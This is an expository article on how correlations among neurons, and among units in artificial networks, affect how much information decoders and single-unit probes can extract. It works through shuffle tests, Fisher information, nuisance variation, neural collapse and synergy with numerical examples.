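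The exact percentages depend on the response model, which explained just under 60% of the variance in the cells' firing rates. Poor fitting doesn't seem to explain the failure, because the single-cell decoder used the same parameters for its cell as the independent group decoder. Ruda and colleagues also reproduced the failure in a simple model with two cells and Gaussian noise.

These losses don't show that the correlations themselves carried information about the stimulus, because a decoder that treats cells as independent can fail even when the correlations don't change with the stimulus. The noise correlations were similar whether the retina saw a checkerboard, a natural film or no stimulus at all. Ruda and colleagues also looked for finer spatial detail in spikes that two cells fired together, and found none.

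### When correlation follows the variance of a stimulus

There is better evidence from some other sensory systems that correlations carry separate information. In *Neural correlations code for stimulus variance*, Metzen, Jamali and colleagues (2013) recorded sensory neurons from the electric sense of fish and from the vestibular system of primates, which senses head movement and balance, using rapidly fluctuating stimuli whose strength changed over time. The firing rate of single neurons followed the mean of the stimulus, while the correlation between neurons' spike trains followed its variance. This result doesn't show what percentage a decoder would gain by using the correlations.

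*Population Coding and Correlated Variability in Electrosensory Pathways* (Hofmann and Chacron, 2018) reviews the evidence from the weakly electric fish *Apteronotus leptorhynchus*. Each fish generates an oscillating electric field, and when two fish meet, their fields combine into a signal that rises and falls rapidly. The size of these swings, called the envelope, changes more slowly as the fish move closer together or further apart. The correlation between sensory neurons follows the envelope even though their mean firing rates don't.

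However, the correlation is nearly the same when the experimenter records the neurons at different times, so most of it can't be noise correlation. Both neurons follow the same rapid signal. When that signal's fluctuations are larger, they account for more of each neuron's activity relative to the variability the neurons don't share, so the correlation rises even without shared noise.

Single neurons might also carry this information. If the signal's swings drive a neuron more strongly, its firing rate should vary more over time, even if its average rate stays the same. A score based on the full distribution of the neuron's rate might then detect the envelope, which a score based only on the average would miss. *Coding stimulus amplitude by correlated neural activity* notes that single neurons respond to envelopes when the stimulus is intense, so the argument for a separate correlation code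 depends on weak stimuli.

The same paper raises the broader objection that correlations often rise and fall with firing rates, as in Latham and Roudi's example of synchrony, and may then add little information beyond the rates. The direction-selective cells in the mouse retina fit this pattern, since the correlation between two cells increased with the geometric mean of their responses (the square root of their product). In these cells, the correlations make the rate code more precise, which is useful even if they add no new message.

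### When correlations cost information

In the cortex, correlations often reduce information. In two motion-sensitive areas of anaesthetised marmosets, for example, noise correlations made it harder for linear classifiers to tell leftward from rightward motion. Classifiers that learned the correlations still did better than those that ignored them. So ignoring correlations can make a classifier worse even when the correlations themselves lower the best achievable performance.

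Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*, measured this loss while two macaques learned to distinguish two orientations 90 degrees apart. Each monkey learned two versions of the task over several weeks: horizontal versus vertical, and one diagonal versus the other. Electrode arrays in visual area V4 recorded an average of 34 units per session in one monkey and 83 in the other. A unit here is a neuron or a small cluster of neurons that the electrode could not separate. To compare sessions fairly, Liu and colleagues used random samples of the same size for each monkey and task, ranging from 17 to 55 units.

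Redundancy here means the linear Fisher information after shuffling trials minus the information in the real responses. It began near zero in all four cases and grew as the monkeys improved. By the end, roughly half of each unit's information was shared with other recorded units. Adding the units' separate scores would therefore have overstated the population's information by a factor of about two. The average noise correlation did not change systematically during learning, so tracking only that average would not have revealed the increase in redundancy.

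As redundancy grew, the recorded units' separate scores rose in all four cases. The information in the real population also rose in three of them, though more slowly, and showed no significant trend in the fourth. The units were therefore not losing information. Liu and colleagues suggest that feedback and connections within the cortex spread information about the task among neurons, so that each neuron carries more of it but less of what it carries is unique. This would contradict the usual view that learning improves performance by reducing harmful correlations.

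Redundancy also depended on what the monkeys were doing. Late in learning, the same units recorded on the same day were significantly more redundant during the task than during passive viewing in three of the four cases. A permanent change in the wiring from the eye to V4 would not readily explain that difference. The difference also means that correlations measured in one behavioural state may not apply in another.

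### Splitting the population to find its limit

A shuffle test measures the effect of correlations in the recorded neurons, but not how much information a much larger population could hold. Le and Wei estimate that limit with split-trial analysis. They divide the recorded neurons into two halves, train a separate decoder on each, and apply both decoders to the same trials. Noise private to one half affects only that half's estimate. Information-limiting noise shifts both estimates in the same direction, so the covariance between the two estimates for a given stimulus measures the variance of that noise.

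Le and Wei simulated three populations: one with independent noise, one in which all responses rose and fell together, and one in which the stimulus itself jittered with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. Only the jitter imposed a ceiling on information, but it left the distribution of noise correlations similar to that of the independent population. The shared rises and falls changed the noise correlations markedly without imposing a ceiling. Using the covariance between the two decoders, Le and Wei identified the population with a ceiling and recovered the ceiling's size.

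They then applied the method to recordings from mice. In the head-direction system, which acts as an internal compass, they analysed 42 sessions with about 100 to 200 cells each. The limiting noise had a standard deviation of about 8 degrees. In the primary visual cortex, they used five sessions with more than 10,000 neurons each and estimated the limiting noise at about 0.8 degrees of stimulus orientation. Decoding from all the recorded neurons still left an error of about 2 degrees, so by this estimate a larger population could do considerably better.

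These figures describe only a ceiling. They don't measure the overall effect of correlations below it or show whether the correlations change with the stimulus. Anything that causes the same error in both decoders also counts as limiting noise, including mistakes in tracking the direction of a mouse's head. The editors of the journal *eLife* called the evidence for the method's robustness incomplete. They wanted concerns about bias resolved and more tests of how the numbers of neurons and trials affect the results.

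### What limited recordings can establish

The main constraint is the number of trials. With 100 repeats of a stimulus, a measured correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.1, which is as large as many correlations in the cortex. The difference between 0.52 and 0.80 in the mouse retina would be easy to detect with that many repeats, but a change from 0.10 to 0.15 would need about 3,200 repeats of each stimulus just to be twice its standard error. Averaging over many pairs can show that correlations tend to change, but not which pairs change, and the effect on the population may depend on which ones do.

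The best linear readout of a whole population depends on the inverse of the covariance matrix, which for a hundred neurons contains 4,950 pairwise covariances. With fewer trials than neurons, the measured matrix has no inverse. With only slightly more trials than neurons, some combinations of neurons will appear by chance to have very little noise, and a direct calculation will overestimate the information. Training a decoder and testing it on new trials avoids this overestimate, but a decoder trained on few trials usually performs worse than the best possible one.

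Le and Wei tested methods for estimating how well a large neural population could distinguish two stimuli. With 500 trials per stimulus, all the methods worked when limiting noise was large. When it was smaller, only split-trial analysis remained reliable, and with much less data it too underestimated how distinguishable the stimuli were.

The number of recorded neurons is a separate limitation. After the monkeys learned to distinguish horizontal from vertical, their choices reflected more information than Liu and colleagues could extract from the recorded units with a linear measure. The monkeys were probably also using other neurons, and more trials with the same recorded units would not have revealed what those neurons carried.

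Information in changing correlations is even harder to rule out. A linear decoder for 100 neurons has 100 weights to learn, and a quadratic decoder has another 5,050 for the squares and pairwise products. If a quadratic decoder trained on a few hundred trials does no better than a linear one, the products may hold no extra information, or there may have been too few trials to learn the weights.

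## If a network gives the same activations every time, what counts as noise?

Neuroscientists measure noise correlations by repeating an input. This would reveal nothing in most trained networks, because the same image or text produces the same activations on every run. Apart from tiny rounding differences, every variance and covariance over repeats is zero. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, but the randomness usually comes from the software that picks the next token from the model's output probabilities, after the network has computed its activations.

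Some networks do have internal noise. In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) studied image classifiers whose first stage imitates the primate visual cortex, including its variability from trial to trial. They call the set of activations that a single image can produce an "exemplar manifold", and the set that many images of one class produce a "class manifold". In a standard network, an unaltered image always produces the same activations, so its exemplar manifold is a single point. A class manifold still has some spread, because photographs of different dogs produce different activations, and this spread can take the place of noise.

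### Letting the rest of the input vary

*Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* develops this idea for brains. It divides each stimulus into the property of interest, s, and everything else, ν, which it calls the nuisance variables. Examples are a face's expression when someone is identifying the face, and the lighting when someone is judging the colour of a surface.

If s and ν both stay fixed, any remaining correlation between two units is noise correlation. If s stays fixed while ν varies, the units can also rise and fall together because both respond to ν. This is nuisance correlation. The law of total covariance adds the two contributions:

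Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ | s) = E_ν[Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ | s, ν)] + Cov_ν(fᵢ(s, ν), fⱼ(s, ν))

The first term is the noise covariance, averaged over the nuisance variables ν. The second measures how the units' mean responses f vary together as ν changes. In a network without internal noise, the first term is zero and f is the activation, so the whole covariance comes from the second term.

Much of the earlier mathematics then carries over. For a property with two values, the difference between the class means, Δμ, replaces the tuning-curve slopes, and the average covariance within a class, Σ̄, replaces the noise covariance. The best linear readout has weights proportional to Σ̄⁻¹Δμ, and Δμᵀ Σ̄⁻¹Δμ measures how well that readout separates the classes. For two units with variances of 1, mean differences of 1 and a nuisance correlation of 0.6, this measure is 1.25, the same as for the two noisy units with slopes (1,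 1).

A later layer can correct for nuisance variation if it can compute ν, whereas no later computation can undo random noise once it has mixed with the signal. Nuisance variation therefore limits what a particular kind of readout can extract, but a more flexible readout may extract more.

### Edges and stripes

The simplest example in *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* has one linear unit, which takes a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses and responds most to edges at one orientation. Swapping black and white flips the sign of its response. Suppose an edge at that orientation produces a response of +3 or −3, depending on which side is white, and an edge 30 degrees away produces +1 or −1.

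If the two polarities are equally common, the unit's mean response is zero at both orientations, but its variance is 9 at the preferred orientation and 1 at the other. The variance therefore carries information about orientation that the mean does not. Squaring the response gives 9 at the preferred orientation and 1 at the other, whatever the polarity. A standard model of complex cells in the visual cortex uses this kind of squaring to explain why they respond to an edge regardless of its polarity.

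A single-unit score that compares means would miss this, but one that uses the unit's full distribution would identify the orientation perfectly, because nothing else varies here.

The paper's second example does involve pairs of units. The stimulus is a striped patch, and the nuisance variable is its phase, which determines where the light and dark stripes fall. Moving the stripes by half a cycle flips the sign of every linear unit's response, so each unit's mean response over all phases is zero. But the covariance between two units still depends on the stripes' orientation.

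An even simpler pair of units shows why. Each unit measures the brightness at one small spot, relative to the average, and the second spot is half a stripe cycle to the right of the first. With vertical stripes, one spot is always as far above average brightness as the other is below it, so the correlation is −1. With horizontal stripes, both spots lie on the same stripe, so the correlation is +1. Stripes tilted 30 degrees from horizontal give a correlation of zero.

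If every phase is equally likely, each unit has the same distribution of responses for every orientation, so neither unit alone carries information about orientation. But the product of the two responses is negative for vertical stripes and positive for horizontal ones, except at the rare phases where both responses are zero. Plotted against each other, the responses form the same X as those to stimuli A and B, with much thinner strokes, even though only the choice of image is random in this system.

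A covariance can be useful even though it is an average over many inputs and a brain or network processes one input at a time. The same is true of a mean. A linear readout uses a single response, which varies around the mean. Similarly, a quadratic readout uses a single set of products of activations, whose average depends on the property.

### The choice of inputs

Nuisance correlations arise from differences among inputs, so they depend on the dataset as well as the network. If every striped patch had the same phase, the mean responses of the same linear units would depend on orientation, and a linear readout could decode orientation from them.

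In the edge example, changing the mix of edges can change a unit's score sharply, even though its weights stay the same. A score based on mean responses is zero when the two polarities are balanced. If 90% of the edges have one polarity, the unit's mean response becomes 2.4 at the preferred orientation and 0.8 at the other, so the score is no longer zero.

The mix of inputs can also differ between the classes that a probe compares. Suppose a researcher probes a language model for sentiment using positive reviews that are all about films and negative reviews that are half about films and half about restaurants. Two units that respond only to the topic, each with an activation of +1 for films and −1 for restaurants, have a covariance of 0 among the positive reviews and 1 among the negative ones. This difference comes only from how the researcher collected the reviews, and it would disappear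 if both classes had the same mix of topics.

Shuffling can help locate the source of a correlation. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* uses two kinds of shuffle. One exchanges responses only between trials that match in both s and ν, which removes noise correlations and keeps nuisance correlations. In a network without noise, this shuffle changes nothing if the match is exact. The other, which is the shuffle test for probes, exchanges responses between any trials with the same s, so it removes nuisance correlations too. A researcher could also use an intermediate shuffle, such as exchanging activations only between reviews with the same sentiment and topic, which would remove correlations due to wording but keep those due to topic.

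### Assuming some noise

Another response to the objection is to add noise to the network. Without noise, Fisher information is infinite or undefined for a quantity that changes the activations smoothly, because even a tiny change in the input produces a different, exactly repeatable response.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, therefore assume that each unit in the last hidden layer has a small amount of noise:

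rᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x) + σ√fᵢ(x) zᵢ

Here x is a position along a continuum of inputs, fᵢ is the unit's activation, and zᵢ is Gaussian noise with variance 1. The noise variance grows in proportion to the activation, much as it does for spike counts. The noise is independent across units.

They compare two kinds of Fisher information. The neural kind, F_code, measures how precisely the noisy activations identify x. The categorical kind, F_cat, measures how quickly the class probabilities change with x. For two classes with probabilities P and 1 − P, it is P′²/[P(1 − P)], which is typically largest near the boundary between them. For a wide layer with weak noise, the mutual information between the class Y and the activations R is approximately

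I(Y; R) ≈ I(Y; X) − ½ ∫ [F_cat(x)/F_code(x)] p(x) dx

The integral is the information lost to noise. To minimise this loss, a network's activations must be most sensitive to x where the class probabilities change fastest. The network should therefore distinguish similar inputs better near a class boundary than well inside a class.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal tested this on a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, trained to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They generated 31 images that changed gradually from a 4 to a 9 and set σ to 0.1. After training, the Fisher information of the last hidden layer was highest around the transition between the two digits. According to their theory, if two classes have different covariances, F_cat generally peaks close to the boundary but slightly to one side of it. In their Gaussian examples, the peak moves towards the class with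 the larger variance.

The shape of this curve is informative, but its height depends on the assumed noise. The mean term for each unit is f′²/(σ²f), so halving σ quadruples it. More importantly, the noise is assumed to be independent across units, which makes their scores add up, so the result can't show whether summing single-unit scores overestimates or underestimates the total. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal note that correlated noise would make the calculation much harder.

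*Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning* measures a layer's sensitivity to orientation without explicitly adding noise. It squares the rate at which each unit's activation changes with orientation and adds the results, which gives the squared length of the gradient. This equals the Fisher information the layer would have if every unit had independent Gaussian noise of variance 1, so it also leaves out any effect of correlations.

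### How a layer turns covariance into a mean

Information that can't be read from single units in one layer can be read from single units in the next. *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (Fischer, René and colleagues, 2022) shows how this happens by tracking the mean and covariance of each class through a network.

A layer first takes weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants. This step transforms the means and the covariances separately, so a difference in covariance alone can't yet produce a difference in means. The nonlinear function that follows mixes them. Fischer and colleagues give a simple example, the function z + αz². If its input has mean μ and variance v, the mean of its output is

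μ + αμ² + αv

Only the variance of each weighted sum appears here, but that variance depends on the covariances between units in the previous layer. For example, if two units' activations r₁ and r₂ each have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, their sum has variance 2(1 + ρ).

The same thing happens with the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. If a Gaussian input has mean zero and standard deviation τ, its mean after ReLU is τ/√(2π). So if r₁ and r₂ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero,

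E[ReLU(r₁ + r₂)] = √((1 + ρ)/π)

The new unit's mean is 0.56 at ρ = 0 and 0.71 at ρ = 0.6, so it depends on the correlation even though neither earlier unit's distribution does. This one unit provides only weak evidence about the correlation, because the difference in means is small compared with its standard deviations of 0.83 and 1.04.

Several such units can do much better together. In the A/B example, x and y are the two counts' deviations from 10. The mean of ReLU(x + y) is about 1.5 under A and 0.5 under B, so even a score that compares means would detect this unit. Suppose the network has four hidden neurons that compute ReLU(x + y), ReLU(−x − y), ReLU(x − y) and ReLU(y − x). Adding the first two and subtracting the last two gives |x + y| − |x − y|, which is positive when x and y have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs. A linear probe on these four neurons therefore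 reaches the best possible accuracy of about 80%, compared with about 62% on the original two units.

The layer changes the form of the information without adding any, so a single-unit score can rise from one layer to the next while the total information stays the same or falls.

Nonlinearities can also turn differences in means into differences in covariance. Suppose the inputs to two ReLU units have standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.6 in both classes, but their means are +3 in one class and −3 in the other. In the first class, nearly all values pass through unchanged, so the outputs have a covariance of about 0.6. In the second class, the outputs are almost always zero, so their covariance is close to zero. But the means alone already separate the classes almost perfectly. Class-dependent covariances are therefore expected among hidden neurons and are weak evidence of extra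 information.

### Experiments with means and covariances

Fischer and colleagues first tested their approach on points in a plane. The points form four round clouds at the corners of a square, with diagonally opposite clouds in the same class. Both classes have a mean of zero and a variance of 0.3 along each axis. The covariance between the axes is +0.25 in one class and −0.25 in the other, or correlations of about +0.83 and −0.83. The best possible accuracy is 97.5%, and ReLU networks trained on sample points averaged 97.0%.

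They also trained networks of ten hidden units on summary statistics instead of points. One version used only the mean and covariance of each class, so only the covariances distinguished the classes. Another used the mean and covariance of each of the four clouds, so the means distinguished the classes. Networks from both versions classified at least 91% of points correctly.

The two versions led to different solutions. When Fischer and colleagues switched a trained network from class covariances to cloud means, its weights began changing about as fast as they had at the start of training. The weights showed no such jump when they switched from cloud means to actual points, so ordinary training seems to find a solution like the one based on cloud means. Which cloud a point came from is a nuisance variable here, so the class information lies in the means or the covariances depending on whether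 we average over the clouds.

Covariances also don't determine how much information the activations carry about the class. If each class were a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as before, the best possible accuracy would be about 81% instead of 97.5%.

Networks trained on real MNIST digits classified about 94% of test images correctly. Networks trained on artificial images, drawn from Gaussian distributions with the same pixel means and covariances as each digit, were about 2.4 percentage points less accurate on real test images. Using only means and covariances within the network's layers as well lowered accuracy by about another 0.9 points. Means and covariances together therefore account for most of the accuracy on this task, but the experiment doesn't show how much the covariances contribute beyond the means.

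These results have limits. The study's fully connected networks got only about 35% right on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Other designs do far better, so the results are weak evidence about networks that classify photographs well. Fischer and colleagues also constructed a task in which the two classes have identical means and covariances and differ only in higher-order statistics. Ordinary networks solved it with about 96% accuracy, while a version limited to means and covariances performed at chance. A quadratic probe on those inputs would fail for the same reason.

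### When variation within a class shrinks

Training can reduce the nuisance variation itself. Fischer and colleagues show that if a network minimises squared error, its expected loss depends only on the mean and covariance of its outputs for each class. The loss is lowest when each class's mean output equals its label and the variance around that mean is zero.

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found a similar effect in the last layer of activations before the output. When training continues after the network classifies every training example correctly, the activations for each class draw together around the class mean. They call this neural collapse. A common measure of it is

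NC₁ = (1/C) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)

where C is the number of classes, Σ_W is the average covariance within a class, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, and † marks a generalised inverse. The measure approaches zero as the classes become tight relative to the distances between them.

Correlations can still differ between classes after collapse, because a correlation coefficient doesn't depend on scale. If every within-class covariance shrinks to a hundredth of its size, the mean term of the Fisher information grows a hundredfold, while the covariance term stays the same. The means then carry so much information about the label that changes in correlation add little.

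The degree of collapse depends on the task. According to *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026), the ratio of variance within classes to variance between them is around 0.0001 on MNIST but above 1 on a reduced version of ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual number of training steps on two image and two text datasets.

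Researchers also disagree about whether collapse extends to new inputs. This matters because they usually test probes on held-out examples. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a network trained on CIFAR-10 collapsed on its training images but not on test images. Galanti and colleagues had found that collapse extends to both test images and new classes.

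Even when a network's activations seem to have collapsed into one cluster per training label, they can still separate classes that the labels combine. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as "airplane or dog", and trained a network on the merged labels. Its last-layer activations collapsed into five clusters, but within each cluster the two original classes formed separate smaller clusters, which were still there after 1,000 passes through the training data.

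To measure how much of the original distinction remained, Yang and colleagues split each of the five clusters in two with an unsupervised method that didn't use the original labels. They then trained a linear classifier on the ten groups. It identified the original classes of test images with more than 93% accuracy, about as well as the same kind of network trained on all ten labels. The small variation within the merged class is therefore signal, not noise, for someone probing whether an image shows an airplane or a dog.

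Collapse is less likely in language models, because the same words can precede many different tokens. In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) examined activations near the end of 14 models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Abrahao grouped the activations by the next token in the text, which is the label these models learn to predict. Variance within the groups made up 79 to 91% of the total in 13 of the models and 69% in the other, GPT-2 XL. This share showed no consistent trend with model size.

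Abrahao argues that this variation stores information about the context. For categories of two tokens, the paper proves that the activations for a category can't collapse to a point if the context helps determine which of the two tokens comes next. Their spread must be at least proportional to the information the context provides about that choice.

These measurements show that language models have plenty of nuisance variation. But total variance leaves out correlations between units, so the measurements don't show whether the correlations in that variation change with the next token or any other property.

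## What can probing one unit at a time miss, and what can it count twice?

Nuisance variation makes the units of a noiseless network rise and fall together, and single-unit scores don't measure this. How much that matters depends on how a researcher uses the scores. The simplest use is to report the best unit's score as a measure of how well the layer represents a property. A researcher might instead add up the scores of all the units, or build a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies the evidence from each unit as if the units were independent within each class.

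### Three small codes

Suppose a layer has two units and a property s is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so there is one bit to learn about s. The three codes below differ in how the units relate to s.

- In the XOR code, each unit is 0 or 1 at random, and s is 1 when the two units differ.
- In the copy code, both units equal s.
- In the shared-noise code, a random bit n has nothing to do with s. Unit 1 equals s + n and unit 2 equals n.

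*Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (Griffith and Koch, 2012) uses the first two as standard examples. Neither XOR unit alone gives any information about s, but the two together determine it. In the shared-noise code, unit 1 determines s when it equals 0 or 2, which happens half the time, and gives no information when it equals 1, so it carries half a bit about s. Unit 2 alone carries no information about s, but subtracting it from unit 1 gives s exactly.

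| Code | Bits in each unit | Best unit | Scores added | Naive Bayes | Both units together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy | 1 and 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared noise | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A linear probe can recover the missing half-bit in the shared-noise code. To do so, it gives unit 2 a weight of −1, the same size as the weight on unit 1, even though unit 2 carries no information about s by itself. A large probe weight is therefore weak evidence that a unit represents the property. A linear probe can't solve XOR.

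The correlation between two units also doesn't show whether one of them is redundant. Over all inputs, the correlation is 0 in the XOR code and about 0.71 in the shared-noise code, but the second unit adds information in both. *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (2021) reaches the same conclusion from similar examples by Guyon and Elisseeff and by Haufe and colleagues.

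Naive Bayes handles perfect copies well but can fail with imperfect ones. Suppose one unit indicates the right class 90% of the time, and a second unit, whose errors are independent of the first's, does so 80% of the time. Naive Bayes gives the first odds of 9 to 1 and the second odds of 4 to 1, so it follows the first when they disagree. If we add an exact copy of the second unit, the two copies together count as 16 to 1 and outweigh the first unit, so accuracy falls from 90% to 80%.

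Averbeck and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a machine reports an unknown number 10,000 times with random errors. Only the first two reports are independent, and the rest repeat the second. The best estimate gives half the weight to the first report, but someone who assumes all the reports are independent gives it one ten-thousandth. The variance of their estimate is about twice that of the best estimate and about 10,000 times what they expect.

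### Synergy and redundancy

Synergy is information that several units carry together but none carries alone, like the bit in the XOR code. Redundancy is information that several units each carry, like the bit in the copy code. An obvious test is to subtract the sum of the single-unit scores from the information in the whole group. For two units, the result is the synergy minus the redundancy, so the two can cancel.

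Griffith and Koch construct a case where the missed information exactly equals the information counted twice. The property has four equally likely values, each made up of a letter and a digit. Both units carry the letter, and the digit is the XOR of two other bits, one in each unit. Probed alone, each unit scores one bit, and together they carry two bits. The two scores add up to the correct total because counting the letter twice makes up for missing the digit.

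Redundancy has a larger effect when there are more units. If ten units all carry the same bit, adding their scores counts that bit nine extra times, so the whole minus the sum stays negative until synergy reaches nine bits. Averbeck and colleagues note that studies using this difference found both synergy and redundancy in pairs of neurons, but almost always found redundancy in larger populations. They find this unsurprising because a population typically uses many neurons to represent a few variables.

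Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, propose measuring synergy and redundancy separately. They define redundancy as the smallest amount of information that any unit provides about each value of the property, averaged over the values. Griffith and Koch object that this compares amounts of information without checking whether the units carry the same information. If two units each specify a different bit of a four-valued property, a measure derived from this definition gives one bit of redundancy and one of synergy, although the units share nothing. Griffith and Koch instead define synergy as the information in the whole group beyond the union of what its units carry, where the union counts shared information once.

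Even in a simple code, the information can be hard to divide into parts. Suppose s is 1 only when two independent random bits are both 1. Each input alone carries 0.31 bits of information about s, and the pair carries 0.81. Griffith and Koch first establish only that the synergy is between 0.19 and 0.5 bits. Probing studies can avoid this problem by reporting the score of each unit and the score of the whole group, which don't depend on how the total is divided.

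Nuisance variables can make unit-by-unit probing count information twice or miss it. According to *Information theoretic measures of neural and behavioural coupling predict representational drift*, two neurons tend to be redundant if their tuning to a second variable is similar, and synergistic if it is dissimilar.

Synergy can also involve more than two units. *All-relevant feature selection using multidimensional filters with exhaustive search* (2017) tests a three-way XOR, where the response depends on whether the product of three variables is negative. None of the three is informative alone or in a pair, so a quadratic probe would also fail. In the paper's larger simulated dataset, scoring variables one at a time still found twelve that were useful for prediction. The paper warns that using them to draw conclusions about how the response arises would be "seriously flawed".

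Scores taken from a model trained on all the variables have similar problems. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) shows that in random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, adding copies of one variable lowers that variable's importance score. In an XOR task, it also raises the other variable's score. A unit's importance score can therefore change even if the unit itself stays the same.

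### Removing correlations and ignoring them

As with recorded neurons, a researcher can shuffle each unit's activations within a class, or keep the original activations and use a decoder whose weights would be best if the units were independent. Kanitscheider, Coen-Cagli and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Fisher Information Accurately in Correlated Neural Populations*, give the linear Fisher information for the original activations, the shuffled ones and this decoder:

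J_joint = f′ᵀ Q⁻¹ f′

J_shuffled = Σᵢ (fᵢ′)² / vᵢ

J_independent = (f′ᵀ D⁻¹ f′)² / (f′ᵀ D⁻¹ Q D⁻¹ f′)

Here D is the covariance matrix Q with everything off the diagonal set to zero. For two units with variance 1, slopes a and b, and correlation ρ, the last formula becomes (a² + b²)² / (a² + b² + 2ρab). At a correlation of 0.6, the three formulas give:

| Slopes (a, b) | Joint | Shuffled | Independent decoder |
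|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.56 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1.25 | 2 | 1.25 |
| (1, −1) | 5 | 2 | 5 |

The shuffled information is the sum of the single-unit scores, so adding scores gives the wrong answer in all three rows. The best unit's score is 1 in every row, which is always too low. The independent decoder loses information only with slopes (1, 0), where it gives the second unit no weight and so can't use it to cancel the first unit's noise. With slopes (1, −1), shuffling removes 60% of the information, but a decoder that ignores the correlation can still extract all of it from the unshuffled responses, because the best weights are +1 and −1 whether or not the noise is correlated.

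Two networks can therefore have identical single-unit scores but hold different amounts of information. Averbeck and colleagues describe simulations in which Seriès and colleagues compared two models of orientation tuning in the visual cortex, one where the tuning comes entirely from the input and one where connections within the cortex sharpen it. Seriès and colleagues matched the models' tuning curves and average variability, but the model without sharpening always held more information. A researcher who compares layers or stages of training by adding up single-unit scores could run into the same problem.

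For mutual information, the shuffled value can differ from the sum of the scores. In the copy code, units don't vary within a class, so shuffling leaves the joint information unchanged at one bit, while the scores add up to two. A shuffle test can therefore show no effect of correlations even when adding scores counts the same information twice. In the XOR code, shuffling reduces the information from one bit to zero, and in the shared-noise code from one bit to half a bit.

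In *Functional Clustering Drives Encoding Improvement in a Developing Brain Network*, Podgorski, Dunfield and Haas (2012) ran both tests on 277 neurons from seven tadpoles that watched bars move in eight directions. Shuffling improved decoding, which suggests that the correlations were mostly errors shared by similarly tuned neurons. But a decoder that ignored the correlations did worse on the real responses. Podgorski and colleagues add that changes in the neurons' responses during the recording could partly explain this loss, because they can make correlations matter to a decoder when they otherwise wouldn't.

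The result of a shuffle test also depends on the readout. *Population Decoding in Rat Barrel Cortex* reports that, in recordings from the part of the rat cortex that processes whisker touch, shuffling improved performance by an average of 44% for a readout that simply pooled the neurons' responses. Shuffling had no systematic effect on the best linear readout, whose weights could already reduce the shared noise.

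How much accuracy a decoder loses by ignoring correlations also depends on the type of decoder. Latham and Roudi construct eight stimuli for which a decoder that assumes independence recovers the correct probability of each stimulus from every response that actually occurs. But when the decoder has to sort the stimuli into two groups with a straight line, the best line under the independence assumption correctly classifies every response from one group and only about 75% of those from the other. A line chosen using the real responses makes no errors.

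In a shuffle test on a network, it is safer to divide the data into training and test sets first and then shuffle each set separately. Otherwise, parts of one input's activations can end up in both sets. A single shuffle also leaves small chance correlations. *Stimulus information guides the emergence of behavior-related signals in primary somatosensory cortex* deals with this by training decoders on 1,000 different shuffles and comparing their median performance with performance on the real responses.

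### Isolating correlations that change

Neither test isolates input-dependent correlation. The correlation is fixed at 0.6 in every row of the table above, and shuffling removes both fixed and changing correlations. A better approach is to compare readouts that differ in which statistics they allow to change between classes.

Suppose that each class c is equally common and has Gaussian activations with mean μ_c and covariance Q_c. The best classifier chooses the class with the largest value of

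−½ log det Q_c − ½ (r − μ_c)ᵀ Q_c⁻¹ (r − μ_c)

The readouts use this same rule but place different restrictions on Q_c:

- **Single unit:** use one unit's mean and variance for each class.
- **Shared covariance:** use all units, with the same Q for every class. The squared terms cancel and leave a linear readout.
- **Class-specific variances:** let each unit's variance depend on the class, but set all correlations to zero.
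- **One correlation matrix:** let variances depend on the class, but give every class the same correlations.
- **Class-specific covariance:** let all variances and covariances depend on the class.

The fourth readout is a control that lets the variances differ between classes but keeps the correlations the same. A covariance equals the correlation times both standard deviations, so it can change with the variances even if the correlation doesn't. The control sets Q_c = S_c R S_c, where S_c is the diagonal matrix of class c's standard deviations and R is the correlation matrix shared by all classes. To estimate R, we can subtract each unit's class mean, divide by its class standard deviation, and compute the correlations over all classes together.

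Two examples show why the control is necessary. In the first, only the correlation differs between stimuli A and B, changing from +0.8 to −0.8. In the second, two units have means of zero and a correlation of 0.6 in both classes, but both variances are 1 in one class and 4 in the other.

| Readout | Only the correlation changes | Only the variances change |
|---|---|---|
| Single unit | 50% | 66% |
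| Shared covariance | 50% | 50% |
| Class-specific variances | 50% | 71% |
| One correlation matrix | 50% | 74% |
| Class-specific covariance | 80% | 74% |

In the second example, the full readout does better than the one with class-specific variances, although the correlation is the same across classes. The control also reaches 74%, so the gain comes from taking a fixed correlation into account. Without the control, this gain could be mistaken for evidence that the correlations carry class information. In the first example, the control stays at chance, and the entire gain appears only with the full readout.

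The best rule for the second example compares x² + y² − 1.2xy with a threshold, where x and y are the two activations. This rule includes the product xy, so finding that a quadratic probe benefits from product terms doesn't show that correlations change either.

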